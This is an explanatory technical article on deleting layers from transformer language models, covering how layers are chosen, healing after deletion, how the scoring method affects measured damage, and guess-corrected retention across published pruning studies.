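# Deleting deep layers from large language models: what survives, what breaks, and what it says about redundancy

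## What does deleting a layer from a language model do?

A large language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment of a passage, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Most such models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer processes text through a stack of layers that share one structure but have different learned weights. Layer deletion, also called depth pruning or layer pruning, means removing whole layers from a trained model and joining the ones that remain.

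Engineers delete layers because a model with fewer layers needs less memory and runs faster. Several models answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well with a quarter or more of their layers removed. This raises the question of whether those layers do very little or do something that multiple-choice questions don't measure. Deleting layers requires access to the model's weights, so the published evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights).

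### From text to next-token probabilities

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. Each vector is a list of numbers, with 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and several thousand in most of the models discussed below. From then on, the model keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream.

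Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between tokens. It computes a "query" from each token's vector and compares it with "keys" computed from that token and all earlier ones. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to form a weighted sum of another set of vectors, the "values". A mask hides later tokens, so each prediction can depend only on the text before it. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, applying a linear map, a simple nonlinear function and another linear map.

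Neither part overwrites the residual stream. Each computes an update and adds it on. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes a layer as two such additions, attention first and feed-forward second. Taken together they give the residual equation:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + fₗ(x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream entering layer ℓ, and fₗ is everything layer ℓ adds. Because layers erase nothing by default, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) likens the vector space to a "workspace" in which later layers can still access the input and the output of every earlier layer.

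Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. In the version that Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed, the network takes the numbers in a vector, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the whole input by ten therefore changes nothing in the output. The original transformer normalised after each addition. Most current models normalise before each part instead, as Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, point out: attention and feed-forward read a normalised copy, while the residual stream itself stays as it is. The residual equation still holds, with the normalisation tucked inside f. One consequence matters for everything that follows. A layer sees the direction of the residual stream and hardly at all its length. (Length has an indirect effect, because an addition of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short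 one, and the stream grows with depth.)

After the last layer, the model normalises the output once more and takes its dot product with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in the Llama-2 models. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so each token gets a single score. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

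### What deletion changes

Take a model with four layers. Applying the residual equation four times gives its final vector as a sum:

x(5) = x(1) + f₁(x(1)) + f₂(x(2)) + f₃(x(3)) + f₄(x(4))

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from the general form of this sum to explain why deletion might work at all. If a model had many terms and they were independent of one another, losing one would hardly matter. But they are not independent, since x(3) already contains whatever layer 2 added. With layer 2 deleted the sum becomes:

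x(1) + f₁(x(1)) + f₃(x(2)) + f₄(x(2) + f₃(x(2)))

Deleting layer 2 removes its contribution and also changes the input to the layers above it. Layer 3 now receives x(2), although it was trained on x(3), and layer 4 receives an input that lacks layer 2's contribution and includes layer 3's altered output. Attention spreads the disturbance further, because layers above the gap also read the altered vectors of other tokens. Gromov and colleagues expected this kind of mismatch to be very damaging in general, unless x(2) and x(3) were nearly the same to begin with, so that layer 3's output would change little. They also expected deleting deep layers to do less damage than deleting shallow ones, because fewer layers come after the gap.

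Deleting layers 3 and 4 is truncation, the deletion of every layer above a chosen depth. It leaves x(3) = x(1) + f₁(x(1)) + f₂(x(2)), where every term is the same as in the intact model. Only the final step gets an unfamiliar input, because it was trained on x(5). Truncation therefore tests whether the answer is already present partway up the stack, in a form the final step can use. Interior deletion, by contrast, removes layers that have kept layers above them, as in the layer 2 example above, so it tests whether the upper layers can continue from an earlier state.

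A method's name does not always show whether it truncates the model or deletes interior layers. The "Reverse Order" method in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removes layers from the end of the model, which is truncation. The simplest method in the Gromov paper, dropping the deepest layers, sounds the same but keeps the last layer, so it is interior deletion. To remove 20 layers from the 80-layer Llama-2-70B, it deletes layers 60 to 79 and connects layer 59 to layer 80.

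There is good reason to keep the last layer. Men and colleagues removed it from Llama-2-7B and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each actual next token (lower is better). On 100 samples from a collection of books, perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only the layer's attention part raised it to just 7.65, while removing only the feed-forward part raised it to 12.35. They interpret this to mean that the last feed-forward part in effect belongs to the output step, which turns the vector into token scores. This fits the similarity measurements of Gromov and colleagues, in which runs of layers that include the last one change the residual stream more than almost any others. In some models, including the small Phi-2, the last few layers seem to matter in the same way.

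### How researchers choose the layers

A model with 80 layers has too many combinations to test them all, so most methods look for layers that barely change the residual stream. They usually find these layers with one of two measures.

Angular distance is the angle between the residual stream at two depths, divided by 180 degrees:

d = (1/π) · arccos( x·y / (|x| |y|) )

Angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Gromov and colleagues compute it only at the last token of each text, because only that token's vector can depend on the whole text. They then average over many texts, using 10,000 samples of web text in their comparison of models.

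Block Influence, from the ShortGPT paper, is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over all tokens. Despite its name, it usually describes a single layer. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same formula. For any one token, Block Influence ranks layers in the same order as the angle between input and output. But at small angles it grows with the square of the angle, so halving the angle cuts Block Influence to a quarter, and very small values are less remarkable than they look. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports cosine similarities above 0.9 for most middle layers of the models it examined, which means a Block Influence below 0.1 but allows an angle of up to 26 degrees between input and output.

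The selection procedure for a run of consecutive layers goes as follows.

1. Decide how many layers, n, to delete.
2. Run the intact model on a set of sample texts and record the residual stream on entering each layer.
3. For every possible starting layer ℓ, compute the average angular distance between x(ℓ) and x(ℓ+n).
4. Pick the start with the smallest distance.
5. Delete the n layers from there on, and feed the input of the first deleted layer into the first kept layer above the gap.
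6. Train the shortened model a little, if needed.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, n is 8, and the smallest distance is at ℓ = 21. Layers 21 to 28 are deleted, so layer 29 receives x(21) instead of x(29).

The ShortGPT procedure is simpler. It scores each layer separately and deletes the layers with the lowest Block Influence, wherever they are in the stack. The deleted layers may therefore be scattered, which Gromov and colleagues argue against because each gap creates its own mismatch. Separate scores can also miss small turns that add up. If eight layers each turn the vector by 6 degrees in the same direction, together they turn it by 48 degrees, but no single score would show this.

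Neither method uses labelled data or the model's final output, which reduces the compute they need but is also their weakness. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher Block Influence tends to raise perplexity more. Garcia objects that similar representations do not imply interchangeable functions. His alternative swaps the positions of two layers and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. On Qwen3-8B, removing the layer selected by this test raised perplexity by 2.5%, compared with 9.6% for the layer selected by a standard similarity measure related to, but distinct from, Block Influence. This is one comparison in a single-author preprint, but a toy calculation shows how such a difference can arise.

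### A small turn that changes the answer

A toy language model has a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. One of its layers receives (3, 4) and changes it to (3.4, 3.7).

The input (3, 4) has length 5, and the output (3.4, 3.7) has length 5.02. Their dot product is 3 × 3.4 + 4 × 3.7 = 25, so the cosine similarity is 25 / (5 × 5.02), or about 0.995, and Block Influence is about 0.005. The angle between them is 5.7 degrees, so the angular distance is about 0.03. Both measures make this layer a strong candidate for deletion.

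Now let the final step compare the vector with A = (0, 1) and B = (1, 0.15).

| Residual stream | Score of A | Score of B | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer, (3, 4) | 4.0 | 3.6 | A |
| After the layer, (3.4, 3.7) | 3.7 | 3.96 | B |

Without the layer the model's top token is A, and with it the top token is B. Softmax gives A about 60% before the layer and B about 56% after it. (The example leaves out the last normalisation. In its simplest form that divides both scores by the same number and cannot change their order.)

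A large turn can be harmless. If the layer had produced (1, 5), the angle would be 26 degrees and Block Influence about 0.1, some twenty times as much as before, yet A would still win by 5 to 1.75. The effect on the prediction depends on whether the change runs along a direction that separates the leading candidates, and on how close those candidates were. Angular distance and Block Influence measure neither. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions and more layers to come, a later layer can also depend on a small update, so the size of an update doesn't show how much it matters there either.

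But when one token leads by a wide margin, small turns rarely change which token ranks first. The example shows only that deleting a layer with a low score can still do harm, and how often it does has to be measured by experiment.

### Healing

Healing is training after deletion that is meant to repair the damage. Gromov and colleagues trained their shortened models on ordinary web text for 5,000 steps, using 164 million tokens for the smaller models and 328 million for those with 13 billion parameters or more. They used QLoRA, which fits on a single graphics card. It keeps the original weights frozen at reduced precision and trains small matrices, which they added to the feed-forward parts. They think this training repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and does not teach the model new facts. They also suggest a more direct repair, which they did not test, that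 would penalise the difference between the input to the layer above the gap in the intact model and its input in the shortened one.

Other studies heal differently. Shrestha and colleagues train the shortened model on the intact model's answers to a collection of prompts. Men and colleagues replace the removed layers with a small feed-forward network before retraining. The amount of training also varies. Shrestha and colleagues examined a publicly released model that had lost half of its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens, several hundred times what the Gromov team used. A score "after healing" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much training the model received and on what text.

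### Two ways of scoring, and a ratio

Researchers mark a shortened model in two main ways, and the choice affects the verdict.

Likelihood scoring tests which of several fixed answers to a question the model assigns the highest probability. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The evaluator appends an answer to the question, runs the model once over the whole string, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens, each given everything before it. The evaluator repeats this for every option and counts the one with the highest total as the model's choice. Long answers add more negative terms, so many tests divide the total by the answer's length. The options may be full sentences scored one at a time, or just the letters A to D after a list of all four answers. *How to Evaluate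 When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes that the letter format also requires the model to see all the alternatives and map its choice to a label.

Generative scoring evaluates text that the model writes itself. The evaluator lets the model write until it stops, extracts the answer, and compares it with a reference or, for program code, runs it. According to *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), likelihood scoring takes one run of the model per candidate answer, while generation takes one run per written token. Likelihood scoring is popular partly because it takes less computation, and partly because a correct written answer can be worded in many ways, and recognising them automatically takes a language model, which is itself what is being tested. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for models fresh from pretraining,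 which may not follow a question-and-answer format, while matching written answers is standard after further training.

Likelihood scoring and generation can give different results for a damaged model. Suppose the correct option is C, and a deletion makes an irrelevant token, such as a line break, the most probable in the vocabulary, with C just behind it. Likelihood scoring compares C only with A, B and D, so the answer counts as right. In generation, the model outputs the line break and has to continue from there. Longer answers widen the gap, because in likelihood scoring the evaluator supplies all the earlier words of the answer, whereas in generation the model builds on its own. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and scored the same test both ways. Under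 likelihood scoring, the damage came from removing the earliest layers, but under generation, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops.

Studies then tend to report retention, the score after deletion divided by the intact model's score. In the ShortGPT experiments, Llama-2-7B averaged 47.78 over a set of benchmarks when intact and 41.24 after losing 27% of its parameters, a retention of 86%. Retention can mislead on multiple-choice tests because guessing earns points. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving, has four options per question, so pure guessing scores 25%. The intact Llama-2-7B scored 45.39 on it, so a version reduced to guessing would still have 55% retention. A fall to 35.2 would count as 78% retention, even though the model had lost half of its margin over chance. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions, guessing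 earns almost nothing, so retention can drop to zero. Comparing retention on the two tests therefore makes the multiple-choice result look better than it is.

### What "semantic processing" can mean here

Semantic processing is the computation of a text's meaning. Nobody can observe it directly, but researchers can measure two kinds of trace it leaves.

The more familiar kind of evidence is performance on comprehension tests. BoolQ is a good example because the model has to infer the answer to a yes/no question from a passage. MMLU is a worse one because a model may understand an exam question but lack the fact needed to answer it. Similarly, a model may follow a word problem but get the arithmetic wrong. Failing such tests is therefore weak evidence of poor comprehension. Successes need checking too, since *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025)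 found that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. One control for a shortened model is to withhold the passage, because if the score doesn't fall, the test wasn't measuring reading.

The other kind of trace is in the residual stream. A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to recover some property of the text from the vectors at a given depth. Gurnee and Tegmark, whose work Gromov and colleagues discuss, used probes to recover geographic features of the text from layers beyond the halfway point. A lens converts the vector at an intermediate depth into next-token probabilities, as if the model ended there, so researchers can see how a prediction settles across the layers. Both methods show that information is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it.

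The residual equation implies that deleting a layer changes nothing below the gap, so a probe placed there gives the same result as in the intact model for the same text. Testing whether meaning survived an interior deletion therefore requires measurements above the gap or at the output. Truncation leaves no layers above the cut, so the remaining question is how well the final step can predict the next token from the last remaining layer's output.

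## How many layers can be removed before question answering fails?

In the best-known deletion experiment, multiple-choice accuracy survives removing between a fifth and a half of a model's layers, then falls to the level of guessing. Gromov and colleagues tested seven open-weight models: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, first-generation Qwen with 7 and 14 billion, Mistral-7B, and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. For each number of layers, they deleted the run of consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance and measured accuracy on MMLU (exam questions) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), with and without healing.

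### A flat stretch, then a drop

As more consecutive layers are deleted, MMLU accuracy stays near the intact model's score, then drops sharply to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The fraction of layers that can be deleted before this drop varies by more than a factor of two between models.

| Model | Layers | Share removed when MMLU falls to chance | Layers removed at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
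| Llama-2-7B, 13B, 70B | 32, 40, 80 | 45–55% | about 14–18, 18–22, 36–44 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | about 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | about 8 |
| Qwen-7B, 14B | 32, 40 | 20% | about 6, 8 |

The paper gives only approximate shares of layers removed, so the layer counts derived from them are also approximate. BoolQ accuracy followed the same pattern, dropping when between 20% and 55% of layers were removed. Healing raised MMLU accuracy a little and allowed slightly more layers to be removed before the drop. It had a larger effect on BoolQ.

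Larger and deeper models could lose more layers before failing. Gromov and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Smaller models may have been trained more relative to their size, leaving fewer parameters to spare, or deeper models may be able to lose more layers because they are deeper. Depth alone can't explain the differences, since Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Qwen-7B all have 32 layers but fail after losing between 6 and 18 of them. The method for selecting layers may also contribute to Qwen's early failure. In the Qwen models, some runs of shallow layers also change the residual stream very little, which Gromov and colleagues think probably explains why accuracy stays flat over a shorter range of removals.

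*Exploring the LLM Journey from Cognition to Expression with Linear Representations* (2024) measured what it calls cognitive capability across the layers of several models and found a plateau. The plateau covers 53% of the layers in Llama-2-7B, 57.5% in Llama-2-13B and 22.5% in Phi-2. These figures are close to the shares in the table, but they come from a different measure, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

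On Llama-2-13B, the result changed little with the order or number of worked examples in the prompt, or with the random seed used in healing. The paper's main text describes prompts with five worked examples and its appendix describes prompts with none, but this discrepancy should therefore matter little. The choice of layers did matter on Llama-2-7B, where deleting random or shallow layers lowered MMLU accuracy more than deleting the run of layers with the smallest angular distance.

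Healing trained very few parameters. Gromov and colleagues froze the original weights, stored them at 4 bits each, and trained low-rank updates, each the product of two thin matrices. If a weight matrix has d rows and k columns, an update of rank r has r(d + k) trainable numbers instead of dk. A feed-forward matrix in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 × 11,008 weights, about 45 million, and a rank-2 update to it has about 30,000. The default rank was 64, but they used 2 for Llama-2-7B, 4 for Mistral-7B and 8 for Llama-2-70B because higher ranks lowered MMLU accuracy. Since they chose these ranks by MMLU score, the healed MMLU curves of the three models are probably slightly too high.

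### Next-token loss rises without a break

The same shortened models give quite different results when measured by next-token loss, the logarithm of perplexity. To compare models with different vocabularies, Gromov and colleagues divide the loss by log V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A model that gives every token the same probability then scores 1. For Llama-2, with V = 32,000, that score corresponds to an undivided loss of about 10.4.

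Before healing, the loss climbs to this level at roughly the same share of removed layers where MMLU accuracy collapses. After healing, it rises slowly and almost linearly, even past that point, and in Llama-2-70B this continues until at least 80% of the layers are removed. A healed Llama-2-70B with 60% of its layers removed therefore scores at chance on MMLU but still predicts web text fairly well. Some of this recovery may be specific to C4, the large collection of web pages used for both healing and measuring the loss, though with separate samples. On Mistral-7B, the higher ranks gave a better loss on C4 but worse MMLU accuracy, which the authors attribute to overfitting.

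Perplexity can also worsen while question-answering accuracy holds. Men and colleagues removed five of the 32 layers from a compressed Llama-2-7B, without healing. MMLU accuracy was 43.17, the same as before, but perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42.

Part of the reason is that likelihood scoring only compares the options with one another. A deletion can lower the probability of all four letters without changing accuracy, whereas the loss reflects every decrease. *Exploring the LLM Journey* reports a similar effect, in which deleting one layer from the plateau lowered the raw scores of A, B, C and D, and infers that such layers only strengthen a prediction that earlier layers have already made.

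That explanation fits the flat stretch better than the drop. The right option leads by more on some questions than on others, so a slowly growing disturbance should flip the answers one after another, and accuracy should fall gradually. A sudden drop suggests that the deletion has reached something needed to answer nearly all the questions. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing smooths the loss but not the accuracy.

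### Dropping the deepest layers by rule

Since the runs of layers with the smallest angular distance are mostly deep, Gromov and colleagues also tested their simplest method, which keeps the last layer, drops the deepest layers before it, and requires no measurement. They compared it with the similarity-based method on Llama-2-70B. Without healing, the simple method's accuracy on both tests soon fell to near chance as more layers were removed, and its loss rose steeply even for small cuts. With healing, the two methods performed almost equally. The similarity-based method kept slightly more accuracy before the drop, while the simple method may have delayed the drop a little.

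Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join and adds no knowledge. The small amount of training supports their view. Llama-2 was originally trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, and the 328 million used for healing are under 0.02% of that. A model is unlikely to relearn the contents of MMLU from so little ordinary web text, so a shortened model that recovers its score after healing must have kept most of the relevant knowledge in its remaining layers.

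Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, studied the role of repair by brute force. They grouped the layers of four models in pairs (and in Qwen3-1.7B also singly) and evaluated about 53,000 shortened versions, covering every combination up to a fixed number of pairs. To repair a model without gradient training, they fit a single matrix by least squares so that the last layer kept before a gap imitated the output of the deleted run of layers, then merged the matrix into that layer's weights.

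Without repair, once four or more pairs were deleted, the combination with the lowest perplexity always consisted of two or three separate runs. The best single run had a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. With repair, the best combination was one or two runs. Gromov and colleagues argue for deleting consecutive layers because every gap creates its own mismatch, but these results show that in these four models the argument holds only with repair. Deleting two nearby layers without repair does more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone, and a single matrix can undo much of this extra damage.

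### A quarter of the layers, without healing

In their main comparison, Men and colleagues removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence, about a quarter of the parameters, from two Llama-2 and two Baichuan2 models, without healing. MMLU scores fell from 45.39 to 43.96 for Llama-2-7B and from 55.00 to 54.69 for Llama-2-13B. (The paper's introduction gives 52.2 for the shortened 13B model, without explaining the difference.) The Baichuan2 models, which were trained mainly on Chinese text, lost more, 8.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 7.4 at 13 billion. Methods that make every layer narrower instead of removing some did much worse at similar reductions in size. One of them, LLM-Pruner, left all four models between 23 and 26, about chance level. As Men and colleagues removed more layers from Llama-2, MMLU accuracy dropped sharply at a particular point, as in the Gromov experiment.

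A pruned model can keep most of its MMLU score and still lose nearly all of its ability to summarise. In the same table, the Llama-2-7B that kept 97% of its MMLU score fell from 19.40 to 0.67 on XSum, where the model writes a one-sentence summary of a news article. Baichuan2-7B fell from 20.82 to 0.04, while the two larger models kept 75% and 61% of their summarisation scores. LaCo, a rival method that merges neighbouring layers, scored 15.64 on XSum with Llama-2-7B but only 26.45 on MMLU, barely above chance. Comparing LaCo with the Block Influence cut on MMLU alone would therefore miss how much better LaCo preserved summarisation in this model.

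Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the near-zero summarisation score in *SimDiff*. When they used the Block Influence method to remove a quarter of Llama-2-7B's layers, the model scored 10.06 on XSum, against 19.67 when intact. They used different sample texts to score the layers, and Men and colleagues had cut slightly more (27.1% of the parameters). Either difference might explain the higher score. The two studies' results are mostly closer on the multiple-choice tests they share, so summarisation seems to be more sensitive to exactly which layers are removed.

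### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from Llama-2, released in 2023, which now looks like a favourable case. Chen and colleagues used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from three models, removed progressively more of them without healing, and tracked perplexity on Wikipedia text. Llama-2-7B degraded gradually, but Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed abruptly once a certain number of layers had been removed.

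Some newer models keep their MMLU accuracy with a quarter of their layers removed. Su and colleagues cut 25% of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B using Block Influence, which selected deep layers, and then applied their linear repair. The models scored 67.1% and 68.4% on MMLU, respectively. The first Qwen models had dropped to chance with about 20% of their layers removed, so this is an improvement within the family, although the repair method also differs. The limit is not much higher. With 15 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers removed (37.5%), every method they compared left accuracy at 26.7% or less, except a search that picked layers by their effect on MMLU validation questions, which reached 53.3%.

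Which layers are removed can matter more than how many. When Su and colleagues chose which layers to remove by their effect on predicting Wikipedia text, MMLU accuracy fell to between 24% and 28%, because MMLU depends on middle layers that barely affect that prediction. This may also explain the sudden drop in the Gromov curves. Removing a block of layers that starts deep and extends towards the shallow ones would have little effect on MMLU until the block reached the middle layers, and would then impair performance on nearly all the questions at once. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is a conjecture because the experiments used different models.

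Removing layers also tends to lower accuracy less on MMLU than on other tests. Su and colleagues averaged accuracy over five other multiple-choice tests of science and common sense, on which guessing scores about 35%. The cut that left Qwen3-14B at 68.4% on MMLU lowered this average from 73.0% to 49.2%. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 72.4% to 59.5%.

The newest model in the study is Qwen3.8-27B, which has 64 layers. Three out of every four use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. Block Influence, which compares a layer's input and output, failed to identify which layers this model could spare. Removing the 16 layers it selected, a quarter of the total, cut the five-test average from 72.8% to 40.6%. A search that tried candidate deletions and scored them on training questions from the five tests found a different set of 16 whose removal left the average at 66.8%. With 24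 layers removed, such a search still kept it at 59.8%.

There is less evidence on reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *E³-Pruner* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-32B, which it treats as a reasoning-focused model. Average accuracy was 75.8% with an eighth of the layers removed and 72.8% with a quarter removed. Elsewhere the paper gives averages of 78.9% and 74.3% for removing 8 and 16 of the model's 64 layers, which are the same fractions. In both sets of results, doubling the number of layers removed lowered average accuracy by 3 to 5 points. These averages over several tests don't measure whether the written reasoning got worse or longer.

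The thresholds in this section may not apply to mixture-of-experts models, since none of the models covered here is of that type. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks, and deleting a layer removes all of that layer's alternatives at once.

### The same deletions, scored by choice and by writing

All the thresholds above come from tests in which the model chooses an answer rather than writing one. Song and colleagues removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the shortened models on MMLU. When the models had to write their answers, they found that removing middle or deep layers did damage that likelihood scoring had hardly shown. The likelihood results followed the same pattern whether they scored the listed options or the answer as a continuation of the text. They conclude that likelihood scoring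 substantially underestimates how fragile a shortened model is.

This comparison is convincing because only the scoring changes, while the questions and the deletions stay fixed. It doesn't show how many layers a model can lose at once. In the abstract, "pruning most layers preserves performance" under likelihood scoring means that any one of most layers can be removed on its own. Experiments by Su and colleagues show that the performance losses from separate deletions don't simply add up.

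Song and colleagues then tried other tasks, again deleting one layer at a time. In the retrieval task, the model has to find the value that belongs to a given key.

| Task | Model | Scoring | Layers whose removal hurt most | Largest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | earliest | 30 points |
| Key-value retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | first few | 80 points |
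| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | likelihood | early, some middle | 6 points |
| GSM8K (written mathematics) | Qwen3-8B | generative | particular layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | over 50 points |

Song and colleagues conclude from results like these that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow layers, while reasoning depends on middle and deep ones. But in the table, the knowledge and retrieval tasks use likelihood scoring and GSM8K uses generative scoring, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of the scoring. On MathQA, the only mathematical task with likelihood scoring, removing any single layer lowered standard accuracy by at most 6 points. Gromov and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the two factors, in which Llama-2-70B wrote out its reasoning before answering knowledge questions. MMLU accuracy still stayed flat over a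 range of deletions, whereas GSM8K accuracy declined with any amount of deletion. The task therefore seems to matter as well as the scoring, at least in that model.

Layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B, and most deletion methods keep the last layer. Its importance on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about the deep layers that those methods remove. The sharp falls at layers 6 and 23 are better evidence. Shrestha and colleagues likewise found that removing a single layer can sharply reduce scores on mathematics and programming, and that the sensitive layers differ between models.

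The retrieval results vary between models too. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near perfect as long as its lowest layers were kept, but the older Llama-1-7B also lost accuracy when Song and colleagues removed layer 8 or layer 10. They traced part of this loss to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. Removing a single head in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

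In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered science questions with and without relevant evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, the model scored higher before any layer was removed and lost less when one was missing. The evidence helped most when the missing layer was a middle or deep one. The remaining layers may therefore still be able to use a fact in the prompt when recalling it has become harder.

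Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, only moderately changed the effect of removing layers. Song and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both could lose 60 points or more on GSM8K when certain shallow or middle layers were removed. The distilled version scored higher when intact and was slightly more robust to losing deep layers.

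They also replaced parts of the distilled model with parts of the original. Replacing the output matrix in a single layer lowered the score by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers but had little effect in the later ones. When they replaced layers cumulatively, the first few replacements lowered the score by up to 40 points. These results indicate that much of what distillation added is in the shallow and middle layers, which fits poorly with the paper's general statement that reasoning relies heavily on the deeper ones.

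### Subtracting what guessing earns

A shortened model can also keep a respectable score by guessing. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, correct for this with a simple formula:

corrected retention = (score after deletion − c) / (intact score − c)

Here c is the score expected from guessing, 0.25 on MMLU. A value of 1 means the model has kept its whole margin over guessing, and 0 means it has kept none. The correction matters most for weak models. Without it, a model reduced to guessing would still show 36% retention if it scored 69% when intact, and 78% if it scored 32%.

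Llama-3.2-1B is a striking example. Dhoka and colleagues removed two of its 16 layers and measured 0.76 of the intact MMLU score, which sounds like moderate damage. Corrected retention was −0.05. The test had 300 questions, and the published figures correspond to 97 right answers before the deletion and 74 after it. Guessing would get 75 on average. (The same cut reduced the model's ability to call software functions to zero.)

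The next table adds their three other small models and applies the formula to the MMLU scores that Men and colleagues published. Neither study healed the models before measuring these scores.

| Model | Removed | Intact MMLU | Retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 layers | 0.32 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 layers | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 layers | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
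| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 layers | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 24% of parameters | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 25% of parameters | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 27% of parameters | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama-2-13B | 25% of parameters | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first two rows are fragile, as Dhoka and colleagues point out, because the intact models scored only 0.07 and 0.11 above chance. With 300 questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 0.025, which is a third of Llama-3.2-1B's margin. The result shows that 0.76 is not evidence that the model's knowledge survived, but it doesn't precisely measure how much was lost, because the test could detect so little knowledge in the intact model.

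The correction barely changes the results for the two Llama-2 models. With the lower score of 52.2 for the 13B model, corrected retention would be 0.91. The flat stretch in the Gromov curves also stays flat after the correction, because accuracy there, too, is near the intact score and well above 25%.

The shortened Llama-2-7B retained less on other tests in the comparison by Men and colleagues. On HellaSwag, it kept 74% of its score but only 61% of its margin over guessing. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, it kept 85% of its score and 59% of its margin. Their average retention also includes CMNLI, a three-option test on which the intact model scored 32.99 and the shortened model 32.95. This counts as almost perfect retention, even though both scores are about what guessing would produce. When the five-test average of Su and colleagues is corrected for guessing in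 the same way, Qwen3-14B keeps about 37% of its margin after losing a quarter of its layers.

BoolQ needs a higher floor than 50% because about 62% of its answers are "yes". In Men and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-13B fell from 82.39 to 62.48. It kept 76% of its score, but a model that always answered "yes" would have done about as well. The score alone doesn't prove that the shortened model did this, but Su and colleagues leave BoolQ out of their average because deletion changes how readily a model answers "yes" or "no", which can move the score by 20 points or more while scores on other tests stay steady. The shortened Llama-2-7B scored 74.71, slightly above its intact score, so it must have done more than answer "yes" every time.

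Models with 7 billion parameters or more can lose about a quarter of their layers, if the layers are well chosen, and keep most of their margin over guessing on MMLU. The four models tested by Men and colleagues kept between 72% and 99% of it. Llama-2 with healing can lose close to half of its layers and still keep most of the margin. On tests of common sense, the share kept is often nearer 60% and sometimes well below that, and the smallest models can lose the whole margin. These scores measure whether a model ranks the right option above the wrong ones. Song and colleagues show that a model can keep much of this ability while getting worse at writing the answer to the same question.

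## Does the model still represent meaning without its deep layers?

Truncation doesn't change the vectors below the cut, so measurements on the intact model can show how much of a text's meaning is represented by that depth. They can't show what remains after interior deletion, which changes everything above the gap. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from intact or truncated models.

### Embedding models cut from language models

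An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Search systems use these vectors to find documents that match a query's meaning even when the wording differs. An embedding model doesn't predict the next token, so it may not need the last layer, which most deletion methods keep. Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) by truncating four language models and turning what remained into embedding models.

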